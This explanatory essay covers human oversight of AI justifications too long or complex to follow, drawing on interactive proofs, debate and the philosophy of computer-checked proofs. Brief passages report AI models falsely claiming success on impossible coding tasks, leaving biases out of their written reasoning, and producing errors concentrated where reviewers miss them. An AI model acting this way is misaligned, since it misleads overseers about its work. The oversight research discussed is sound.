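# When justifications from AI systems exceed what a human reviewer can follow

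## What does it mean for a justification to be correct but too long to follow?

An AI system can usually give a justification, meaning the reasons it offers for accepting its conclusion or allowing its proposed action. A reviewer, the person who must decide whether to accept, would ordinarily read those reasons and judge them. Some justifications are now correct but too long or complex for any person to take in. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct before mathematicians had explained its new ideas. AI safety researchers study what a reviewer can know in such a case and what it then means to oversee the system. They have borrowed much of their vocabulary from the computer science of proofs.

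Suppose an AI system that maintains a bank's payment software submits a change of 40,000 lines, with an argument that every payment will still go out exactly once, for the right amount, to the right account. An engineer at the bank has to approve or refuse the change. If she reads 200 lines an hour, she needs 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, in which the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. At that pace, she would need about 20 to 33 weeks.

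Even 200 hours of review would not make her certain. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. It found 200 lines an hour or less to be an effective rate, meaning that the reviews caught more than half of the defects. An engineer who read every line should still expect to miss many of them.

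A person follows a justification when the reasons themselves convince them. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro (2023) calls a proof transferable when a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem from the proof and prior knowledge alone. The engineer would follow the safety argument if it convinced her in that way, without requiring her to trust whoever wrote it. A justification is surveyable if it is short and clear enough for one person to check from beginning to end. An argument is correct if its steps hold and together establish the conclusion, whether or not anybody ever reads it.

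### Four ways to exceed a reviewer

The most obvious reason the engineer can't follow the payment change is its length. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty with reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Auditors could store and study these traces, but the traces are usually too long for people to review. Length alone is the least serious difficulty, because ten engineers could split the 40,000 lines and read them in 20 hours each, provided that someone who reads only one part can see any fault in it.

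Extra time and extra readers often won't help much if no single reader can keep all the relevant details in mind at once. Suppose new code charges a customer twice only when a connection drops, the software tries again, the exchange rate has changed in between, the duplicate filter therefore receives a different amount, and the nightly settlement has already begun. Each condition is harmless alone, and a reader has to consider all five together to see the fault. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested this limit with graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others, making the problem hard to solve piece by piece. Participants were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. This was one laboratory task, and engineers have diagrams, notes and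 tests to help them, so the exact limit may not apply to code.

The engineer may also lack the expertise. She may know the code but not the settlement rules of every country where the bank operates, and then she can't follow an argument that depends on those rules, even if it fills only a page. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questioned another about its answers and accepted or rejected them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, the verdicts fell to near chance, which the paper attributes to the questioning model's lack of domain knowledge. A person reviewing work outside her field has the same handicap. The bank can hire a settlement lawyer to fill the engineer's gap, but it has no one to hire if no human has the expertise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some arguments from advanced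 AI systems may be this hard to review because they rest on concepts foreign to people or on rules of thumb learned from patterns in vast amounts of data.

Reviewers may be unable to keep up with the volume of justifications even when each one is short enough to follow. At Meta, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the number of lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the increase in changes per developer. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing roughly three times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. AI review tools may not solve the problem, as developers who used them in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported no less difficulty in keeping up. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate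 Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) think that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding, and they already find fewer human review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects.

In practice, the four occur together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details of what an AI agent has done as dense, lengthy, quick to arrive, and scattered across components that may change or disappear before anyone looks at them.

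### When reading stops being evidence

Suppose the engineer gives up following the argument and skims it. It includes numbered steps, mentions of the right modules, and responses to the obvious worries. A flawed argument for an unsafe change could include all of these too. The central difficulty is that a correct argument looks the same as a flawed one to someone who cannot follow it.

Suppose 95 out of 100 changes like this one are safe. The reviewer's impression of the argument can move her estimate away from 95% only if safe and unsafe changes give her that impression at different rates. If the rates are the same, Bayes' rule leaves her estimate at 95%, where it was before she opened the file.

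Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which can make this problem worse because a flaw becomes rarer only if people notice it and give it a low rating. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also cite a 2026 test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples when given impossible coding tasks.

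The difficulty is older than AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the theory of AI oversight, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office in New York but drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and voted for those laws had the full text but did not know how much power they were giving him.

So the engineer needs a source of evidence other than reading, one whose result would probably have been different if the change were unsafe. A pass on a test that unsafe changes tend to fail would qualify. So would a capable opponent's failure to find a fault, if there is good reason to think the opponent would have found one if there were one.

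### Short for an AI, long for a person

The engineer might ask the AI to spell out every step until she can follow it, but the argument may then become too long for her to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes steps that an AI can judge from steps that a human can judge. The AI-judgeable safety argument for the payment change might have 300 steps. One might state that a certain way of retrying a failed payment can never send the money twice. The AI may judge that step reliably because it has learned from many programs how such code behaves. The engineer can't tell by looking whether it is true, so she needs it broken into smaller steps about each state the software can be in when the connection drops, each simple enough for her to judge. If each of the 300 steps expands into 1,000 smaller ones, the human-judgeable argument has 300,000 steps, which would take her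 5,000 hours to check at one minute each.

The essay grants that a translation of the AI's argument into steps a person could judge must exist, since the AI's work and human judgement are both computations. But the translation can be too long to follow. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple model computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, an argument of *n* steps in one form needs at most some fixed power of *n* in the other. Squaring turns 300 steps into 90,000, and cubing turns them into 27 million. Learned rules of thumb are the worst case. A system may apply such a rule in a moment, while the full grounds for it, in steps a person could judge, are comparable in size to the whole body of text on which the system trained. Even the AI could not feasibly write out a justification of that length.

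### Reasons and causes

A justification may also differ from a faithful record of what caused the AI's choice. The AI might have chosen its method of retrying payments because similar code scored well in training, then given a correct argument that the method never pays twice. That argument would still justify the method, even though it didn't lead the AI to choose it. Even a completely honest account of how the AI came to write the code would not show that the code is safe.

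A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Research with AI Agents* recounts experiments in which language models followed societal biases without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and cites later work that found the same in current reasoning models. The justification a model writes for its audience can also differ from that reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) treated them as separate texts, had models defend each under criticism, and found that they defended the reasoning better. This may be partly because the models could see both texts when defending the reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification. Outsiders cannot always compare the two texts, because many newer models, including GPT-5.4, return their reasoning in encrypted form.

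An explanation may not show how a model reached its answer, so *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes checking what the explanation asserts. The reviewer decides from checks on the claim, without access to the model's internal state, an approach the paper calls "verifiability without transparency". For the bank, such checks could settle whether this change is safe, but not what the AI was aiming at, which matters if the bank wants to predict the system's behaviour in cases that nobody checks.

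### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of error

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker overseer supervise a system that outperforms it on the task. Much of the research concerns training. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model learning to identify which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of its records. An expert could read everything and mark the model's answer, but this would be unreasonably expensive for a single training example. The bank's engineer faces the same problem after training, when the system is in use. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

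The theory behind many of these methods comes from interactive proofs, in which a prover offers a justification and a weaker verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. In the payment case the AI is the prover and the engineer is the verifier. She can go wrong by approving an unsafe change, after which customers pay twice. She can also go wrong by refusing a safe one, in which case the bank loses the improvement. A checking procedure has soundness if it rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. It has completeness if it usually accepts a true claim that the prover defends honestly. With δ and γ for the error rates that the bank will tolerate:

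- Soundness: P(accept) ≤ δ for every false claim and every strategy of the prover.
- Completeness: P(accept) ≥ 1 − γ for every true claim with an honest prover.

The definitions are stricter about soundness. In the protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), for example, the honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation, but soundness holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. That suits an engineer who does not know how good the AI is at misleading her.

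Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, since refusing every change is perfectly sound and approving every change is perfectly complete. Approving only some of the changes doesn't help an engineer who cannot tell correct arguments from flawed ones. If she approves 70% of the safe changes and 70% of the unsafe ones, she wrongly refuses 30% of the safe changes and wrongly approves 70% of the unsafe ones. These two error rates add up to 100% whatever fraction she approves. A useful procedure has to bring the sum below 100%.

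The soundness error also differs from the chance that an approved change is unsafe, which depends on what share of the AI's submitted changes are safe. Suppose δ is 10% and γ is 20%. If 95 of 100 changes are safe, she approves 76 safe ones and on average half an unsafe one, so about one approval in 150 is a mistake. If only 50 are safe, one approval in nine is a mistake.

Classical theory assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes and find that adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass but also raises the chance that a mistake will cause a true claim to be rejected. Suppose the engineer misreads one check in fifty, and any misreading makes her refuse a safe change. A safe change that must pass twenty checks then has a 67% chance of approval.

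Researchers offer the reviewer several remedies. She could ask for a shorter justification from a system trained to write arguments that people can check. Decomposition splits the argument into small steps, which different people or systems judge separately. In debate, a second AI argues against the first, and she judges the dispute, ideally by looking only at the step they disagree about. In a spot-check, she closely examines a few parts of the change, usually picked at random. Or she could trust a verified process, such as a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step of a proof in a formal language), and read only the exact claim that the proof establishes.

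## Can anyone know a conclusion whose proof no person has read?

Centuries before computers could write proofs, philosophers worried about proofs too long to hold in the mind. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of the 1620s, Descartes allowed two routes to certain knowledge, intuition and deduction. Intuition is a grasp so clear that it leaves no room for doubt, such as seeing that a triangle has three sides. Deduction links one intuition to the next. By the end of a long deduction, the thinker no longer has the early steps in view and can only remember having found them sound. The certainty of the conclusion then depends on memory, which Descartes calls "perishable and weak" in Rule XI.

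His remedy was for someone who has learnt how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E to go through the series repeatedly, until they hardly need memory and the whole seems present at once. They must not skip a step, because "the least omission breaks the chain". This might work for five magnitudes, but not for the 300,000 small steps that the bank's engineer would face. In Rule VII, Descartes grants that some lists are too long to go through item by item in a lifetime, and advises sorting the items into classes so that looking at one class, or one member of each, may be enough. The reader then has to be sure that the classes cover everything.

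In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume doubted that practice could bring certainty at all. Even if the rules of arithmetic are infallible, people make mistakes in applying them, so anyone who finishes a proof has to consider how often they have gone wrong before. Hume concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability". He noticed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he runs over his proof, more so when his friends approve it, and most of all when the whole learned world agrees. He took this gradual growth as a sign that the confidence had been a matter of probability all along.

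### Does repeated doubt destroy belief?

Hume then pushed the argument further. A reasoner who has estimated his own reliability must allow that the estimate may be wrong, then that this allowance may be wrong, and so on without end. Each new doubt weakens the original belief, and Hume concluded that nothing finite can survive endless reductions. If he was right, nobody can rationally believe the result of any proof, whether or not a person has read it.

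The arithmetic does not support him, because an endless series of reductions can stop well short of zero if the reductions shrink quickly enough. If the first doubt removes 1% of the reasoner's confidence, the second 0.5% of what remains, the third 0.25%, and so on, about 98% of the confidence survives. Belief disappears only if the doubts shrink too slowly or not at all. If each doubt removes 1% of what remains, a hundred doubts leave 37% of the original confidence, and a thousand leave almost nothing.

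Doubt about an estimate also does not have to lower it. If the engineer thinks she judges 90% of such arguments correctly, then realises her true rate could equally well be 85% or 95%, the average is still 90%. Further reflection should lower the figure only if it gives her reason to think she has been overrating herself. Even if she discovered that her judgement was worthless, her confidence that an argument is sound should then equal the share of such arguments that are sound, which may be high.

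Hume did not think anybody could sincerely hold these doubts. He believed they lose their force because following them strains the mind, and he used this to argue that belief is closer to feeling than to thought. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, an essay on the argument, reports that Thomas Reid attacked it while agreeing that reason cannot defend itself, and that David Stove ranked it among the worst arguments ever to fool a genius. This criticism does not refute Hume's first step, that anyone who relies on a long proof relies on a probability that depends on the proof's length.

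### How error accumulates along a chain

If each step is right with probability *r*, and errors occur independently, then a chain of *n* steps contains no error with probability *r*ⁿ. For steps that are each 99.9% reliable:

P(no error in 1,000 steps) = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of having made no mistake has already fallen to one half after 693 steps. To have a 99% chance of completing 300,000 steps without a mistake, the engineer would have to average no more than one mistake in about 30 million steps. For the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, counting each line as a step, the limit is about one in 1.7 billion.

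These figures are the chance that every step in the chain is correct, which is usually lower than the chance that the conclusion is true. Mathematicians often find a mistake in a published proof and repair it without giving up the theorem. A mistake in a safety argument may be more likely to make the conclusion false, since one unnoticed case can be enough to make customers pay twice.

Independence is also a strong assumption. A reader who errs on 1% of steps one day in ten, and never on other days, averages one slip per thousand steps. Because her slips are clustered, she gets through 1,000 steps in a day without one about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if they were independent.

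Correlation does harm when the people or systems checking the chain tend to miss the same flaws. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws will both miss only 1% of them if their misses are independent. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they will both miss 5.5%, and if they miss exactly the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other language models to find what is wrong with a promising mathematical argument. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as settling the matter, because their errors are not independent.

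Hume's merchants had a better safeguard because they relied on the "artificial structure" of their accounts as well as on the accountant's skill. Hume probably meant double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two places so that many slips make the totals disagree. Mathematics has a similar safeguard when several routes lead to the same result. If ten independent routes each have only a 37% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is.

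*Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) uses this idea to explain why mathematicians trust long proofs. It examined the network of dependencies in machine-aided proofs. The force of any single path between two claims decays exponentially, but the number of distinct paths rises, and in the paper's model confidence can jump from uncertainty to near-certainty at reasonable error rates. Because the model describes how people form beliefs, it explains mathematicians' confidence more directly than it shows that they are right. If several paths relied on the same mistaken definition, they would all fail.

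A check by a different method is less likely to share the original's mistakes. In 1989 a huge computer search showed that a projective plane of order 10, a particular finite arrangement of points and lines, does not exist. Nobody could read through the whole search. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) reports that mathematicians have since confirmed the result with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true. The second proof is also enormous, but it is unlikely to repeat a fault in the original search program.

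### The four-colour theorem

The modern debate about unread proofs began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some map needs a fifth colour and considering the smallest such map. They showed that this map must contain at least one of roughly 1,800 arrangements of regions, and that each arrangement is reducible, meaning that a map containing it can be replaced by a smaller map whose four-colouring would yield a four-colouring of the original. The smallest counterexample therefore cannot exist.

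A computer did the work on reducibility. According to the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, one kind of arrangement alone takes a million steps. A person working eight hours a day, at one second per step, would need 35 days to complete them.

Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that mathematicians had let experiment into their subject by accepting this proof. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone and empirical if it rests partly on observation, and they had usually placed mathematics in the first group. His argument can be set out as follows:

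1. A traditional proof is surveyable, so a mathematician can go through it and become convinced by reasoning alone.
2. No mathematician has surveyed the whole proof that the arrangements are reducible.
3. Mathematicians believe this part because a certain machine, running a certain program, reported success for every arrangement.
4. That the machine gave this report, and that such machines are reliable, are empirical claims.
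5. The grounds for believing the theorem are therefore partly empirical.
6. Mathematicians rightly accept the theorem, so some mathematical knowledge is partly empirical and the concept of proof has changed.

Tymoczko also told a story about Martian mathematicians who had a brilliant colleague named Simon. At first Simon proved his results in the usual way. Later he just announced them, and other Martians began to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable. The story fits current AI systems even more closely. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the best of them as seeming oracular, since a user can receive an answer without doing any of the intellectual work behind it.

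Teller (1980), in *Computer Proof*, rejected the first premise as an account of what a proof is. In his view, surveyability helps people check whether they have a proof, but a proof that nobody can survey is still a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken changed how proofs are checked without changing the concept of proof. Nesterov (2026) recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. This formal definition supports Teller's view because it does not mention a reader. But Teller's reply does not resolve the reviewer's difficulty, because she still needs grounds for thinking that what she has is a proof.

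Detlefsen and Luker (1980), in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, accepted that the evidence was partly empirical but denied that this was new. Anyone who trusts a long hand calculation also assumes that whoever did it was reliable, which is Hume's point again. Swart (1980) argued instead that all mathematical truths can count as a priori, however people arrive at them. He also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

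Other philosophers questioned whether running the program was an experiment. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the debate drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. If a second run had given a different answer, mathematicians would have looked for a fault in the machine or the program, rather than concluding that reducibility had changed between runs. This is a fair objection to calling the theorem an experimental finding, but it is weaker against the fourth premise, because a reader of the printout still has to assume that no such fault occurred.

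### Can a machine pass on its warrant?

Burge (1998), in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, argued against the move from the fourth premise to the fifth. He began with memory, as Descartes had. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday may use it today without first testing her memory, and nobody would say that her theorem now rests on an experiment. Memory preserves her warrant for the lemma (whatever entitles her to believe it) without adding to it.

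Burge thought that people can receive warrant from one another in much the same way. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* explains that perceiving what someone says is supposed to be "purely preservative", like remembering an earlier step. *Cognition through Understanding* calls the resulting warrant an entitlement, which people can have even if they cannot cite reasons for the belief. On this account, Appel and Haken were entitled to accept the computer's output unless they had reason to suspect a fault.

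The comparison with memory is open to doubt. A person learns that the machine reported success by looking at the printout, and this observation seems to be part of her grounds for believing the theorem. A speaker, unlike a memory, can also intend to deceive. A default entitlement to believe reports is therefore least reassuring when the prover may be dishonest, which is the case soundness is meant to cover.

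In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey accept Burge's conclusion about Appel and Haken but limit it to programs that automate human forms of reasoning. Appel and Haken could in principle have said which arrangement their computer was checking at any moment and how it was checking it. Nobody can give such an account of a large language model. If a model only outputs the claim that a theorem is true, its past successes may make the claim probable, but they do not give the reader a priori knowledge.

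Duede and Davey think there is a way round this. The model can write out a proof, however long, for a simple program that checks each inference as a human logician would. The justification for believing the conclusion then comes from the checker, whose workings people understand, even though the proof came from an opaque system. The proof assistant Lean does this kind of checking, but it has had a bug, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions, so the justification can be lost.

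*A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) presents less of a break between 1976 and the present, because in both cases the machines do what people tell them to do. The old mainframe only executed its users' program, while recent AI systems have done higher-level tasks with less direct instruction. That difference matters a good deal to a reviewer. Appel and Haken could inspect the rule that their machine applied to every arrangement, but the bank's engineer has no such rule to inspect when the AI simply tells her that a change is safe.

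She doesn't need to settle whether her warrant is a priori. Either way, she would lose it if she learned that the checker was faulty, and its strength depends on how likely such a fault is.

### Relying on other people

Mathematicians have not read the proofs of most theorems they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this is rational. If one person has good reasons to think that another has good reasons for a claim, the first has good reasons to believe it too. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such cases. Either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

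In the physics case, some person had each part of the evidence. With a proof that no person has read, the engineer can ask a colleague, who can ask a specialist, but none of them has followed the argument. Hardwig's principle can then support her belief only if the AI counts as having good reasons, or if evidence that a process is reliable can substitute for an expert who has them.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) would have doubted that anything could replace the experts. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem as colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, where a mistake would probably show up, and not from the written proof alone. They opposed attempts to prove computer programs correct because they thought such proofs would be so long and dull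 that nobody would read or discuss them.

The argument is right about the loss, but social checking has failed too. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Mathematicians may also trust a proof for reasons that have little to do with its content. In *the four color theorem* (2009), Lipton wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken without any first-hand knowledge of their work. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he admired Haken's modesty in crediting four-fifths of the solution to earlier mathematicians. He also mentioned that several details in their proof had turned out to be wrong and needed repair.

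In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) explained what a reader gains from a proof that does not require this sort of trust. He asked why mathematicians refuse to count some extremely reliable arguments as proofs. A computer can test whether a large number is prime by choosing random numbers and making a quick calculation with each. A number that is not prime passes one round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes fifty rounds with probability at most 4⁻⁵⁰, less than one in 10³⁰. Hardly any long proof written by a person is as reliable.

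Easwaran answered that the argument is not transferable, because an expert cannot become convinced just by considering its steps. A reader of the list of fifty numbers cannot tell whether the author chose them at random or searched for ones that would pass, and so has to trust the author.

The reader can restore some independence by rerunning the test with new random numbers. Readers can similarly recheck formal proofs written by AI. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading the formal proofs from a large release of mathematics by OpenAI and checking them with his own tools, without understanding any of them. He no longer had to take OpenAI's word that the checks succeeded, though he still had to trust the checking software.

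Some mathematicians do not think anyone can know a conclusion whose proof no person has read. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. By the standard he recommends, he does not know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, likewise value proofs because a person can in principle check one without trusting anyone else.

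Under Friedman's standard, mathematicians would not know most of the theorems they use, including many with readable proofs. De Toffoli and Duede avoid this by requiring only that a check be possible in principle. It is harder to say how much their condition requires when the readable version would fill 60,000 pages, the length Landymore (2026) gives for the Riemann proof in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At ten pages a day, one reading would take more than sixteen years.

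### Relying on a process

Scientists who use computer simulations faced a similar problem before AI systems wrote proofs. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether its results deserve belief. It is essentially opaque if she could not know all of this, given her nature. The bank's 40,000 lines are opaque to the engineer today but perhaps not essentially so. A large simulation run, with billions of operations, is essentially opaque to everyone.

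Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argued that scientists can be justified in believing the results anyway. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. The person does not have to follow the computation. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability, and each has a counterpart at the bank:

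- Verification and validation: engineers test whether the code meets its specification and whether its output matches real payment records.
- Robustness: the result stays the same when they vary the assumptions or use a different implementation.
- Track record: they look at how earlier changes from the same system turned out.
- Expert knowledge: people who understand payments and software judge whether the methods suit the problem.

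This gives the engineer an alternative to reading. It also makes her justification depend on which group of cases she uses to measure the AI's reliability, a choice the theory does not settle. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The AI might get 99% of all software changes right but only 70% of changes to the code that retries failed payments. If she is reviewing a change to that code, both figures describe a process that produced it. She should prefer the narrower figure if she has enough cases to estimate it, but a new kind of change may have no close precedents.

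A track record also requires someone to have found the right answers. For tasks that no person can check, the engineer has to extrapolate from tasks that people can check, and that extrapolation is uncertain. It may be more dangerous if developers trained the AI on human approval, because Bowkis and colleagues' argument about such training implies that the record will look best on errors that reviewers fail to notice.

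Laurence BonJour raised a more general objection to theories of this kind in 1980. He imagined a clairvoyant whose powers are completely reliable but who has no reason to think so, and argued that the clairvoyant's beliefs are irrational even when they are true. Durán and Formanek's four sources partly meet this objection because they give people reasons to trust the process. But experts can supply such reasons only if they understand some of how the process works. Computational reliabilism therefore reduces how much a reviewer needs to understand, but cannot remove the need altogether.

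Mathematicians disagree about whether they should accept instruments on these terms. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians were used to being both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two roles. *When is a computer proof a proof?* resists the comparison with astronomy, where observational error has always been part of the work, because mathematics is supposed to be different. Hume's argument makes it hard to see that difference as one between certainty and probability. It lies more in what a reader can get from a proof besides confidence that the conclusion is true.

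### Knowing that, knowing why and being able to defend it

Mathematicians now have strong grounds for believing that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If reliable checking can give knowledge, they know it. In the days after the announcement, though, they lacked an explanation. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The same gap lay behind much of the unease about the four-colour theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote William Thurston, who thought that the objectors wanted to understand the proof, and that few doubted it or the theorem. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a proof can certify that a conclusion follows without making clear why it holds. It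 predicts that AI will produce certified proofs much faster than people can absorb the ideas in them.

Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are trying to do, even if it is correct. They recall Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would ruin mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their concepts and methods while searching for proofs. But Weatherall and Wolfson grant that knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others. That concession matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have proved many results that assume it, and knowing it to be true would establish those results.

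People can also gain understanding from an argument that is wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson point to Henri Poincaré, whose founding papers in topology contained serious errors that led to some of the field's most fruitful ideas. A reviewer who gains new insight from an AI's explanation should therefore not take that insight as evidence that the argument is correct.

Knowing why the code is safe helps the bank when it next changes the code. Suppose someone shortens the waiting time between retries. An engineer who knows only that the present code never pays twice cannot tell whether the changed code will be safe, but one who knows that safety depends on a unique number attached to each payment can see that the waiting time does not matter, provided the number stays the same.

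Defending a conclusion takes still more. Descartes remarked that a person could memorise every proof others had given and still not be a mathematician without the ability to solve new problems. Friedman describes the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account, in which deductive reasoning has the structure of a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists until compelled to agree. Friedman's teachers trained him by raising objections as the sceptic does, often to claims they already believed. Someone who has only memorised a proof can repeat its steps but may have no reply to an objection it does not address.

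A paper by a human author used to give some assurance that at least one person could answer questions about it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* compares two hypothetical, identical papers, one written without any AI and the other entirely by AI. The proofs are equally good, but readers of the second paper cannot presume that somebody has engaged with the argument. A person may still study that paper and learn to explain and defend it.

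The bank's engineer might have excellent evidence that the change is safe and still be in this position. She can explain to an auditor how she knows by describing the tests, the checker and the system's record. But if the auditor asks what happens when the exchange rate moves between two attempts at the same payment, she has to ask the AI, and then she needs a reason to believe its answer.

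## How well do people judge long arguments?

To measure how well people check arguments, researchers need arguments whose faults they already know. These are much easier to write in ten lines than in a thousand pages, so most of the direct evidence comes from texts far shorter than the 40,000-line change that the bank's engineer has to approve.

### Mathematicians reading short proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight research mathematicians judge up to eight arguments in number theory, each between 4 and 20 lines long. None specialised in number theory, and nobody spent more than twenty minutes on one argument. All eight rejected the three arguments that contained clear errors.

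Weber had written one of the three himself as a trap. Its nine lines were supposed to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. Multiply them all together and add 4.
2. The result also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
3. Every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1.
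4. None of the primes on the list divides the result, which is a contradiction.

The third step is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor is 3. The other steps are fine, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) used the same three flawed arguments and three others, none longer than about nine lines. A camera recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read the arguments on a screen. The mathematicians again rejected every flawed argument. The undergraduates accepted the flawed arguments in 28 of 54 verdicts, about the rate expected from guessing. Across the two studies, mathematicians gave 60 verdicts on these flawed arguments, all correct.

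The two groups took similar amounts of time, so hurrying does not explain why the students did worse. But the students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another. The time the bank's engineer spent on a file would therefore be a poor measure of how well she had checked it.

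Mathematicians had more trouble confirming that a proof was valid than rejecting an invalid one. The longest argument in Weber's study was a valid 20-line proof about perfect numbers, which are numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors. Four of the eight mathematicians accepted it. The other four could not tell whether one step was justified, though one of them called the proof "probably valid". In prover-verifier terms, the mathematicians did well on soundness and less well on completeness. A single hard step stopped the four who were unsure, which suggests that difficulty mattered more than length.

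Even with short proofs, the mathematicians did not prove every step to themselves. Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a statement that needed checking. The reader accepted the statement at once without comment on 122 of them, relied on examples on 19, and worked out a full proof on only 15. One mathematician accepted a general claim about powers of 3 after calculating that 3² + 1 is 10. Weber suggests that readers may have wanted high confidence in such a step rather than certainty. That is reasonable in a short proof that an expert mostly understands, but a long argument contains many more steps that readers could accept without being certain of them.

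The reading was also slow. Five of the eight mathematicians got through only two of the four harder arguments, 29 lines in all, in a session of up to 45 minutes. At that rate, about 40 lines an hour, a 40-page paper with 40 lines to a page would take a full working week. The mathematicians were thinking aloud, which probably slowed them down, but research papers are also harder than these arguments.

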